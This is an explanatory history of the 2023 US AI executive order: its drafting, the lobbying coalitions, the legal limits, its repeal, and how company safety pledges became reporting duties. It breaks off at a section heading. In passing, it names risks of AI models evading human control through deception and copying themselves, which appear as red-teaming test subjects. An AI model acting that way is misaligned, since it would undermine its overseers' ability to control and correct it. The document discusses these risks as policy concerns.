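# The 2023 US AI Executive Order: Which Coalitions Shaped It, What Each Obtained and What Lasted

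## How the order was written and who tried to shape it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It was the broadest action on AI that the US government had taken up to then. It contained more than a hundred tasks for federal agencies, on subjects ranging from reports about the largest AI models to the software that landlords use to screen tenants. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but agencies kept some of what they had built under it.

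Several coalitions tried to shape the text. "Coalition" here means organizations and people who pressed for similar provisions, whether or not they coordinated. Some of them got much less than the published text suggests at first reading, partly because of the limits on what an executive order can do.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch. Its force comes from the Constitution or from statutes that Congress has already passed, so a president cannot use an order to create a new statute or to spend money that Congress has not provided. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. A new president can also revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, whereas an agency withdrawing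 a finished regulation usually has to go through a new round of public notice and comment. Much of what agencies produced under Biden's order was guidance, which they can withdraw without that process.

Section 13 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains the usual limits. Agencies had to work within existing law and the funding Congress provided, and nobody outside government gained a right to sue under it. A rejected tenant, for example, could not sue on the ground that an agency had ignored the order's instructions. In IEEE Spectrum's *What You Need to Know About Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023), Lee Tiedrich, who studies AI policy at Duke University, called the order a "creative" package within the executive branch's power.

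Biden had to rely on existing powers to bind private companies. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defense, to require reports from developers of the largest models. For checks on the foreign customers of American cloud-computing firms, he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. For laboratories that buy synthetic DNA, the order relied on conditions that agencies could attach to research grants. Most of its other provisions on private conduct led to guidance, reports or lists of best practices.

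The order's instructions to agencies also vary in force, usually according to the verb. "Shall" is a command. The Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports from AI developers within 90 days, and a secretary who declined would have been defying the president. "Shall consider" obliges an official only to think about something. In section 5, Biden told the Secretary of State to consider a new rule on which exchange visitors must spend two years at home before they can stay on in the United States, and a secretary who considered the idea and dropped it would have complied. A passage in section 6 is weaker still, requiring agency heads only to consider encouraging the adoption of best practices for employers once the Labor Department had written them.

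The word "encouraged" creates no obligation, and Biden used it mainly for independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, which Congress made partly independent of the White House. In 2023 the law protected most of their heads from dismissal over policy disagreements, and presidents had generally made requests of such bodies instead of giving them orders. The order's definition of "agency" excludes them. Under one sentence in section 7, the Secretary of Housing "shall" issue guidance on tenant screening, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so. The wording for the Federal Trade Commission on competition in AI is even weaker, since the commission "is encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate, whether" to use its existing powers.

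The independent regulators had some of the most direct authority over lending, telecommunications and unfair business practices. A group that wanted action in those fields could find that the order mentioned its subject but did not require action.

### The drafting, May to October 2023

Public accounts of the drafting come mostly from the people who ran it, and they agree that Biden took a personal interest. Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, demonstrated ChatGPT to him about six months before the signing, according to the TIME profile *Arati Prabhakar*. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. In June Biden met civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed, according to the Associated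 Press report *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly...* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023).

On 21 July seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on safety testing, security and the labeling of AI-generated content. The White House also announced that day that it was developing an executive order. Eight more companies joined the commitments on 12 September. By then Biden's Cabinet and science advisory council were also discussing AI, which each did at two meetings before the order was ready. On 26 October Biden went through the order with aides in the Oval Office, in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70. He signed it four days later.

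Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and Bruce Reed, his deputy for policy, were the senior aides who described the work to the Associated Press. Zients recalled Biden telling the staff that they could not move "at a normal government pace". Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who studied AI, cybersecurity and statecraft, had joined the White House in 2021 and became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to an interview on Audioboom. The host of a later talk at the think tank CSIS (2024) said Buchanan led policy work on AI in the chief of staff's office. Prabhakar's office and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding instructions to federal agencies, had large parts in the final text.

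Barack Obama was an unusual addition to the people shaping the order. According to an NBC News report relayed by The Blaze, Biden asked the former president in June to work with the White House team, and Obama then gave input to Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Obama also contacted AI company leaders, advocates and academics, according to an aide cited in Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*. People without direct access to the White House could therefore have reached the drafters through him. Nobody has published a list of the people Obama spoke to or what they asked for.

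Reed's role continued after the signing. Section 12 created a White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies' work and made the deputy chief of staff for policy its chair. Reed was convening it by January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). A coalition that had Reed's attention during the drafting probably had another chance to press its case while agencies turned the order into rules and guidance.

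The table covers the whole document. Its last column roughly shows who cared most about each part, but does not yet show who got what they wanted.

| Section | Subject | Main matter | Coalitions most concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Purpose, principles, definitions | Eight guiding principles; which agencies and AI models the order covers | All |
| 4 | Safety and security | Reports on large models, foreign cloud customers, DNA screening, content labeling, a study of openly published models | National security specialists, existential-risk organizations, companies, open-source advocates |
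| 5 | Innovation and competition | Visas, shared research computing, patents and copyright, small firms | Companies, universities |
| 6 | Workers | Reports on job losses; best practices for employers | Unions |
| 7 | Civil rights | Criminal justice, public benefits, hiring, housing | Civil rights groups |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers, students | Health, transport, education, communications | Civil rights and consumer groups |
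| 9 | Privacy | Personal data that agencies buy; privacy technology | Civil rights groups |
| 10 | Government's own use of AI | Required safeguards, chief AI officers, hiring of specialists | Civil rights groups, companies that sell to government |
| 11 | Work abroad | Technical standards, agreements with allies | Companies, national security specialists |
| 12–13 | Execution and legal limits | White House AI Council; no new right to sue | None in particular |

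Before the signing, an official told reporters that the deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days, with safety and security first. But the order's shortest deadlines, 30 days, went to the Transportation Department and to a board that funds government technology, and several tasks on hiring and immigration were due at 45 days, before any of the safety reports. The National Science Foundation had 540 days to set up new research institutes. OMB's guidance on labeling the government's own content was the last of three consecutive steps whose deadlines totaled 600 days. Both periods ran past the end of Biden's term.

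### The coalitions

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and their allies worried about harm that automated systems were already causing, such as biased hiring decisions and mistaken arrests after facial recognition matches. They wanted the White House to make its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding. The Blueprint, published in October 2022, set out five principles for automated systems. The groups had direct access to the administration, and ReNika Moore of the ACLU told Boak and O'Brien about meetings with the White House. They also had the sympathy of former officials such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write such principles in the administration. He named the use of AI by police and at the border as one of the government's hardest problems.

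Unions, led by the AFL-CIO federation, feared that employers would use AI to watch workers more closely, speed up their work or replace them. They mainly asked that workers have a say in how employers introduce the technology, including through collective bargaining. The unions and the civil rights groups were longtime Democratic allies, and the Associated Press described the pressure from both on the White House as significant.

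The companies were only partly united. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the frontier companies, which train the most capable general models; Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also had large stakes. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, an idea that many smaller developers disliked. Most of the large firms wanted easier visas and federal testing standards close to their own voluntary commitments. They feared rules that would slow their releases or differ from state to state. Their chief executives could get a meeting with the president or vice president, which few other groups could count on.

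National security specialists worked at think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security, at universities and inside the government. They feared that AI would help hostile states or terrorists build weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and that foreign developers would rent American computing power to do it. They asked the government to learn more about who was training large models, and where. Their expertise was their best means of influence, since officials asked them for analysis and hired some of them.

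Existential-risk organizations are mainly concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These groups wanted outside audits of the largest models and government oversight of their training, in some proposals through licenses. They worked through open letters, research and a network of donors and policy staff.

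The last two coalitions overlap in people, funding and requests. A duty to report large training runs is as useful to an analyst who worries about a foreign cyber program as to one who worries about developers losing control of a system. Both concerns appear in the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", its term for a large general model that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The definition's examples are help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. RAND has people working on both concerns, and a spokesperson told Fox News that its researchers supplied analysis for the order at policymakers' request. In such cases it may be impossible to divide the credit, and the content of a provision is not enough to show that one of the two coalitions "won" it.

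Open-source advocates included the Mozilla Foundation, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and many academics, and Meta was a powerful ally on this one issue. They asked the government not to restrict the publication of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run or alter it. They feared that licensing or security controls would leave a few large firms in control of AI. They made their case mainly through public argument. After the signing, they could also make it in a formal public consultation on open weights, which Biden ordered in section 4.6 without limiting the release of weights.

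### How to judge influence

A group's request that resembles the final text does little to prove the group's influence, because the drafters were hearing similar advice from many sources and already planned to do some of what it recommended. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's reporters, who thought the order's size suggested an effort to paper over tension between rival factions on AI. If they are right, the White House covered many groups' subjects because it wanted everybody to find something in the order, and the presence of a passage is weak evidence that anyone's lobbying put it there.

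Dates are the easiest evidence to check. To have influenced the order, a request must have been made before 30 October 2023, and preferably well before the Oval Office review four days earlier, when large changes were probably no longer practical. An early date shows only that influence was possible.

Wording that appears first in a group's proposal and then in the order is better evidence of influence, if it is distinctive enough. An unusual number or a rare combination of conditions would count for much more than a general statement. Fox News relied on a general statement when it suggested that the order mirrored the goals of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that pays for much of the work on existential risk. It cited a sentence in the order's opening paragraph about reducing AI's risks in order to enjoy its benefits, which nearly every coalition could have written.

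In section 10, Biden told OMB to require safeguards for the government's own use of AI, and the text cites the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as one of their sources. Civil rights groups had been asking for something of this sort. But Prabhakar's office had published the Blueprint a year earlier, so the passage is also evidence that the administration was following its own policy. It doesn't show whether the White House would have made those safeguards binding without outside pressure.

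Evidence that the president already intended to do what a coalition wanted can considerably weaken its claim to have shaped the order, even when the dates and wording fit. On labeling, for example, Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned that a few seconds of recorded speech are enough to clone a voice. The reporters gave such fakes as the reason the president made labeling a priority, so companies and advocates who had asked for labels were requesting something he already wanted. Reed also recalled watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with Biden in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and said it gave the president more to worry about. Biden could therefore have come to fear uncontrolled AI without any lobbying, though the film should not be credited with section 4.

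Insiders' accounts can settle questions that the order's text cannot, but aides like to show a president in command, and organizations tend to exaggerate or play down their part depending on who is asking. The most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interest or that a second participant confirms. No such statement is public for most provisions of this order.

The order's drafts would be the most useful evidence of who shaped it. They fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. According to the Biden Library, Biden's records open to Freedom of Information Act requests on 20 January 2030, although archivists may release some earlier. A departing president can close certain categories, including confidential advice, for up to twelve years, which in Biden's case would be until January 2037. Anyone can already file requests with the Commerce Department or OMB, but agencies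 may withhold their internal deliberations.

Even the 2030 date is uncertain, because the Trump administration is contesting the records law itself. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department declared the act unconstitutional. A federal judge ordered White House staff on 20 May to keep obeying it, and the administration appealed, according to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026). American Oversight, a party to the case, has warned that the Justice Department's view could also endanger access to earlier presidents' records. In October the appeals judges questioned the government's argument, Hallas reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (2026).

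Until the drafts are released, nobody outside the process can say who first proposed a particular number or definition, which agency objected to it, or whether "shall" was weakened to "consider". Defensive lobbying is the hardest to trace. If a group persuaded the White House to drop a clause in September 2023, it may have had more influence than any other group, but the published order would contain no sign of it.

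## The campaign against the order and its repeal

Opponents of the order left a fuller public record than the people who lobbied over its drafts, because they campaigned mostly after the signing and wanted public attention. They were mainly technology trade groups, venture investors, free-market think tanks and Republican officeholders. Several of them liked parts of the order and thought Congress should decide the rest. Republicans, however, promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the entire order.

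### The opposing coalition

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, attacked the order on the day Biden signed it. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" that would keep new companies out of the market, in NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. But the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) was "pleased with much of" the order. Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that welcomed the order, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023). A trade group's statement is therefore poor evidence of what any one of its large members wanted.

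Venture investors were among the loudest critics. Andreessen Horowitz, an early Silicon Valley investor in Facebook and Lyft, sent Biden a letter of objection within days of the order. The heads of the coding company Replit, the French AI developer Mistral and the e-commerce company Shopify also signed it, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the firm, then argued in Washington against using computing power to decide which models the order covered, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). He also wrote that "every penny we donate" would support like-minded candidates or oppose those hostile to the industry.

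Republicans in Congress focused on Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden would use emergency powers for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024) reported that Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were looking for ways to amend the Act so that it could not be used to require the reports.

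In November 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of the libertarian network founded by the Koch brothers, asked the Commerce Department for its records on the use of emergency powers. It sued for them on 26 January 2024, according to Americans for Prosperity (2024). In February, the attorneys general of 20 states, all Republicans, sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a joint letter of protest. On 21 March, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina chaired a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI".

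### The arguments and the replies

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, gave Mace's subcommittee the fullest version of the legal argument, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He said the Act exists to protect American industry's ability to supply what national defense needs. American firms already led the world in supplying AI, he argued, so there was no shortage to fix, and reports about risk would not have increased the supply anyway. He also argued that the president could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI. Mace added that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had no natural end.

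Biden's earlier uses of the Act make the objection look stronger. The Washington Times (2024) noted that he had invoked it to increase vaccine production, relieve a shortage of baby formula and promote renewable energy. In each case he aimed to increase supply.

The administration replied that AI was a defense matter and that the reporting requirement was modest. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the president used the Act "because there is — no kidding — a national security concern". A Commerce spokesperson told Chatterjee and Bordelon that the reports were an "information-gathering exercise" covering a limited set of advanced models. When Representative Jay Obernolte pressed Raimondo in June 2024, she said defense technology now included AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones, according to the transcript in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary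 Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Her answer explains why AI matters to defense but doesn't address the objection that the Act is about production.

The statute offers a better defense. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden relied on Title VII of the Act, which contains a power to gather information. Biden did not use Title I, which lets a president force companies to accept government contracts. If Congress granted a separate power to collect information, the reports did not have to raise output by themselves. An opponent could still answer that the information has to serve the Act's purposes, and a January 2025 Mercatus Center paper argued that the Act did not cover the reporting rules.

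Szabo had expected "a swift rebuke from the courts", but no court ruled on the question before the repeal made it moot. The Koch-backed group had urged Congress to reform the Act or let it lapse. Congress did not let it lapse, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the power Republicans had called overreach.

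Some critics said the order would hurt small firms. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that reporting to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. This was a weak argument about small firms, because the order's reporting threshold was so high that probably no model released by then had crossed it, and the companies close to it were among the richest in the industry. Chilson made a subtler and stronger argument, quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024), that a growing company might keep its models artificially small to stay below the threshold.

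Chilson also objected that the order defined AI so broadly that agencies carrying out its other tasks could regulate ordinary software in schools, hospitals or transport. This is the stronger version of the objection, since those tasks had no computing threshold. But Biden took the definition from a statute, and Trump used the same definition in the order that set out his replacement policy.

Biden had tried to answer the small-firm complaint in advance. In section 2 of the order, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), he promised a market in which "small developers and entrepreneurs can continue to drive innovation". He also called dominant firms' control of chips, computing power and data a risk to competitors. These were statements of principle, and the matching request to the Federal Trade Commission was among the weakest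 in the order.

Marc Andreessen, Horowitz's co-founder, went further and argued that large companies wanted regulation to shut out startups and open-source developers. According to Fortune (2023), he was already saying so in July 2023, more than three months before the order was issued. Some evidence supported the charge. Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both supported licensing. When the Department of Homeland Security set up the AI safety board that the order called for, two people at Andreessen's firm complained in The Wall Street Journal that none of its 22 members represented a startup.

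The order contained no licensing scheme, though, and its one new duty on AI developers applied to the largest. Google and Amazon's own trade association fought the order, which is hard to explain if Biden wrote it to protect them. Andreessen Horowitz also had a direct financial interest, since it invested in companies that hoped to compete with the leading developers.

The objection about speech came mainly from the attorneys general. According to Fox News, they feared that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that was to write testing guidelines, would "push a partisan agenda of censorship". The Utah Attorney General's office, in a summary of the letter, warned of political bias in the treatment of "disinformation". The order listed disinformation among AI's possible harms in its opening paragraph and defined red-teaming to include the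 search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". At the hearing, Chilson predicted that people would hesitate to use AI to say things officials might dislike.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, replied that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability for high-stakes uses of AI. The order's text mostly supports her. It gave no official the power to forbid a model's answers, and NIST's guidelines were voluntary. The critics had a stronger case about informal pressure, because a company that wants federal business has reason to follow even voluntary guidance. The order also let agencies decide which outputs counted as harmful.

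These arguments reflected a dispute over who should make AI policy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had testified alongside Chilson, later told a reporter that the order had "derailed the bipartisan momentum" for legislation. Representative Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, blamed Congress, which by his count had passed 31 laws that session, half of them to name post offices. No one can test whether a major AI bill would have passed without the order, but given Connolly's count, it seems unlikely.

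Even the sharpest critics saw some value in the order. Mace said she was glad about the provisions for hiring AI specialists and contracting with AI companies, and Chilson thought the work on the government's own use of AI could be productive. This made agencies more likely to keep those parts under a Republican president.

### From the platform to the repeal

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began signaling on the campaign trail that he would cancel it, according to Fortune (2024). Delegates to the Republican convention adopted the party's platform on 15 July 2024, a week after a party committee approved it, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. In it they called the order "dangerous", accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage omitted the Defense Production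 Act, which had been the main subject of the campaign in Congress.

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in a podcast the next day. Andreessen said the order would create "an OPEC of AI", and that White House officials had told the two men the government could classify whole areas of mathematics to stop dangerous research. The evidence for that conversation is the investors' own account. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, also reported that Andreessen's "final straw" was a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, so the order was only one of their grievances. The endorsement came too late to explain the platform's pledge. The firm could have influenced Trump's circle earlier, but the dates make it more likely that he had already decided.

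By then, Trump's allies were drafting a replacement that called for "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, "industry-led" bodies to evaluate AI models and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", according to The Washington Post's *Trump allies draft AI order to launch Manhattan Projects for defense* (2024). Of these ideas, only the review appeared in Trump's AI order of January 2025.

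Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, published in the Federal Register (2025) as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. It revoked a list of orders and memoranda, which Trump later counted as 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is listed between one on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump's opening paragraph attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, and gives no reason specific to AI. In section 3 he told two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate.

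Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Some summaries, including Brownstein's *AI on the Prize*, attribute the revocation to this second order. Its introduction does refer to revoking AI policies, but Trump had already revoked Biden's order by then.

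In section 5, Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order. They were to identify anything that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where the law allowed. Until they could finish, they were to grant every available exemption. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise two 2024 memoranda, M-24-10 on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it.

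### What revocation did not undo

The revocation did not by itself cancel the agencies' work. Section 5 is the best evidence of this, since OMB would otherwise have had no memoranda left to revise. The revocation ended the president's instruction and anything that existed only through it, such as unmet deadlines and the White House AI Council. Actions that officials had already taken under the instruction usually had a separate legal basis.

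A finished report never had legal force, and anyone can keep using its findings after the repeal, even if an agency removes it from its website. An OMB memorandum binds agencies under the OMB director's authority until the director withdraws or replaces it. If an agency has written a safeguard into a signed grant, the recipient must normally follow it until the agency changes the award or the award ends, though officials can leave it out of later grants. A contract binds both sides until they amend it or it ends. Officials can terminate most federal contracts early, but they generally have to settle the contractor's costs.

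Programs that rest on a statute or on money from Congress are the hardest for a president to remove, because the president can ask Congress to end them but cannot repeal the statute. Defense One (2024) said the order's results included a final rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements in health programs to AI. The rule did not depend on Biden's order, because its authority comes from the Affordable Care Act.

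Legal survival can still mean little in practice. An agency can keep a memorandum on its books while nobody checks compliance, and the exemptions in section 5 let officials weaken a rule long before they could formally repeal it. A provision of Biden's order that did not simply stay in place could meet any of four fates:

| Fate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | Officials canceled a finished measure and put nothing comparable in its place |
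| Left unfinished | Officials had not completed the measure by 20 January 2025, and nobody resumed the work |
| Replaced by a revised version | Officials issued a new document on the same subject and kept part of the old content |
| Reappearing in another law or order | Congress, a state or a later president adopted a similar requirement on separate authority |

These can overlap, since an agency may drop a measure that a state legislature then takes up. Distinguishing withdrawal from replacement is also partly a matter of judgment, because a new document may keep the old title and little else. A measure that reappears did not necessarily come from Biden's order. In June 2026, for instance, Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to CNAS (2026), and officials could have wanted that without any precedent. Buchanan would probably see some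 continuity. He told Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that the Biden team's work was a foundation for problems the next administration would have to address.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump released the replacement policy, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who by then held the three adviser posts named in Executive Order 14179, were responsible for it. Dean Ball and Sriram Krishnan, both senior policy advisers, played important roles, according to DeepLearning.AI's *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*. The plan aims for faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership abroad. It consists of recommendations, nearly all of which the executive branch could act on without new legislation. Like much of Biden's order, it depends on agencies to carry it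 out, and a later president could drop it.

Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, which Jones (2025), in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda*, described as meant to replace Biden's "safety-first directives". One promotes exports of American AI. Another speeds up permits for large data centers, including those with at least $500 million in committed investment, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*. Biden had issued an order on data centers in January 2025, and Republicans told reporters at the time that it fit some of their goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden’s AI and Energy Order* (2025). Trump left it off the list of orders he repealed on his first day.

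The remaining order bars agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias, which Trump defined to include diversity programs and critical race theory, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In the plan itself, the White House recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidelines on AI risk. The attorneys general had warned in 2024 that a president might use federal AI policy to favor one side's politics. Trump's order applies only to government purchases, but companies that want those sales must meet its condition on model output, whereas NIST's guidelines are voluntary.

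## Company safety commitments and the testing and labelling provisions

The order's provisions on testing, model security and labeling address many of the same subjects as the voluntary commitments AI companies had made at the White House a few months earlier. Biden turned some of the pledges into reporting requirements, assigned others to federal agencies as tasks and left a few out. Two of the companies had also publicly called for federal licensing of the most powerful models, a much stronger measure, but the order contains no licensing requirement.

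### The commitments of 2023

The White House seems to have asked for safety commitments before the companies offered any. Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023. Three weeks later, Microsoft published a policy paper, *Governing AI* (2023), which it said was partly a response to a White House call for commitments. It offered several, including an annual report on AI transparency. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies asked for and got a further meeting on cybersecurity. Officials also consulted 20 foreign governments. In an NBC News account relayed by The Blaze, aides to Biden and Obama said Obama had helped prepare the companies to accept testing of their models before release. The negotiating drafts are not public, so it is unclear who proposed each pledge or what the companies turned down.

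On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. The most detailed concerns red-teaming, structured testing designed to make a system fail or do harm. The companies promised to test their models internally and with independent experts, and to pay particular attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination.

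These promises covered few models at first, because pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company could therefore keep selling its existing models without new tests and without breaking its pledges. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* singled out this explicit focus on frontier models as notable.

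Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September. For these firms, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under the July wording, some of them might never have built a model that was covered. But the new text loosened the testing commitment, because companies had to consider the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

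Many of the pledges described what leading companies already did. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that many established firms already hired independent testers, and that the agreement included no way to check whether companies kept their promises. Zients said the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reported that there was no exact plan for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose public promises deceive consumers, but it would have struggled to prove a breach of commitments worded this loosely.

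Biden's advisers did not present the pledges as sufficient. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), Prabhakar said that market pressures limit how far individual companies can go. The July document, which the companies signed, described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Outside government, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security also wanted binding rules to follow, according to CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

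### From pledges to provisions

The table compares the eight commitments with the order Biden signed in October.

| Commitment | Nearest provision in the order | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, internal and external | Developers report test results; NIST writes testing guidelines | Duty to report, and an agency task |
| Sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | Developers of the largest models report to the government | Duty in part; nothing on sharing between companies |
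| Protecting unreleased model weights | Developers report who holds the weights and how they protect them | Duty to report |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | None | Nothing |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Commerce studies methods and writes guidance; OMB covers the government's own content | Agency task |
| Publishing models' capabilities and limits | None; developers' reports go to the government | Nothing |
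| Research on bias, privacy and other societal risks | Federal work on civil rights and privacy | Agency task |
| Using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Federal research programs | Agency task |

Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines to help developers run red-team tests. Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) required developers of dual-use foundation models, which in practice meant models above a very high threshold of computing power, to send the government their results from tests based on those guidelines. Until NIST finished the guidelines, developers had to send the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

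Those four subjects match the first four in the July commitments, in the same sequence and slightly narrower form. The match is unusually strong textual evidence that the drafters worked from the commitments or from a source common to both texts. It doesn't show that the companies wrote the list, because the White House negotiated the commitments and may have proposed the list itself. The order's interim list omits the commitments' fifth subject, societal risks such as discrimination. NIST could have restored it, since the order defines red-teaming to include searching for discriminatory outputs.

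The order's reporting duty was legally binding, unlike the companies' pledge, but it covered less. The companies had promised to run tests, use independent experts for some of them and publish the results. The order required developers to report on testing, but it did not require outside testers and did not clearly require any tests. A developer that had run none before NIST's guidelines appeared would have had no results to report.

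Section 4.2(a)(i)(B) has a similar gap. In July the companies had promised to restrict unreleased weights to staff who needed access, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely. The order required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of any dual-use foundation model, and what physical and digital measures protected those weights. It set no minimum standard, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. A report could still have been useful, because an official who learned of weak protection at one company could raise it privately.

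According to his aides, Biden felt more strongly about labeling than about any other subject, but section 4.5 put no duty on companies. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-generated content, and on ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Commerce then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance, and OMB had a further 180 days to tell agencies how to label the content they publish, which was the only content Biden arranged to have labeled.

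The companies had promised more on labeling than the order required, including tools that let people check whether a company's system had made a given image or recording. But their pledge covered only audio and visual content, while the order's definition of watermarking also includes text. The order most likely required less than the companies had promised because of a lack of legal power. When Microsoft proposed a labeling duty in May, it said the duty would require new laws.

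### The license the companies asked for

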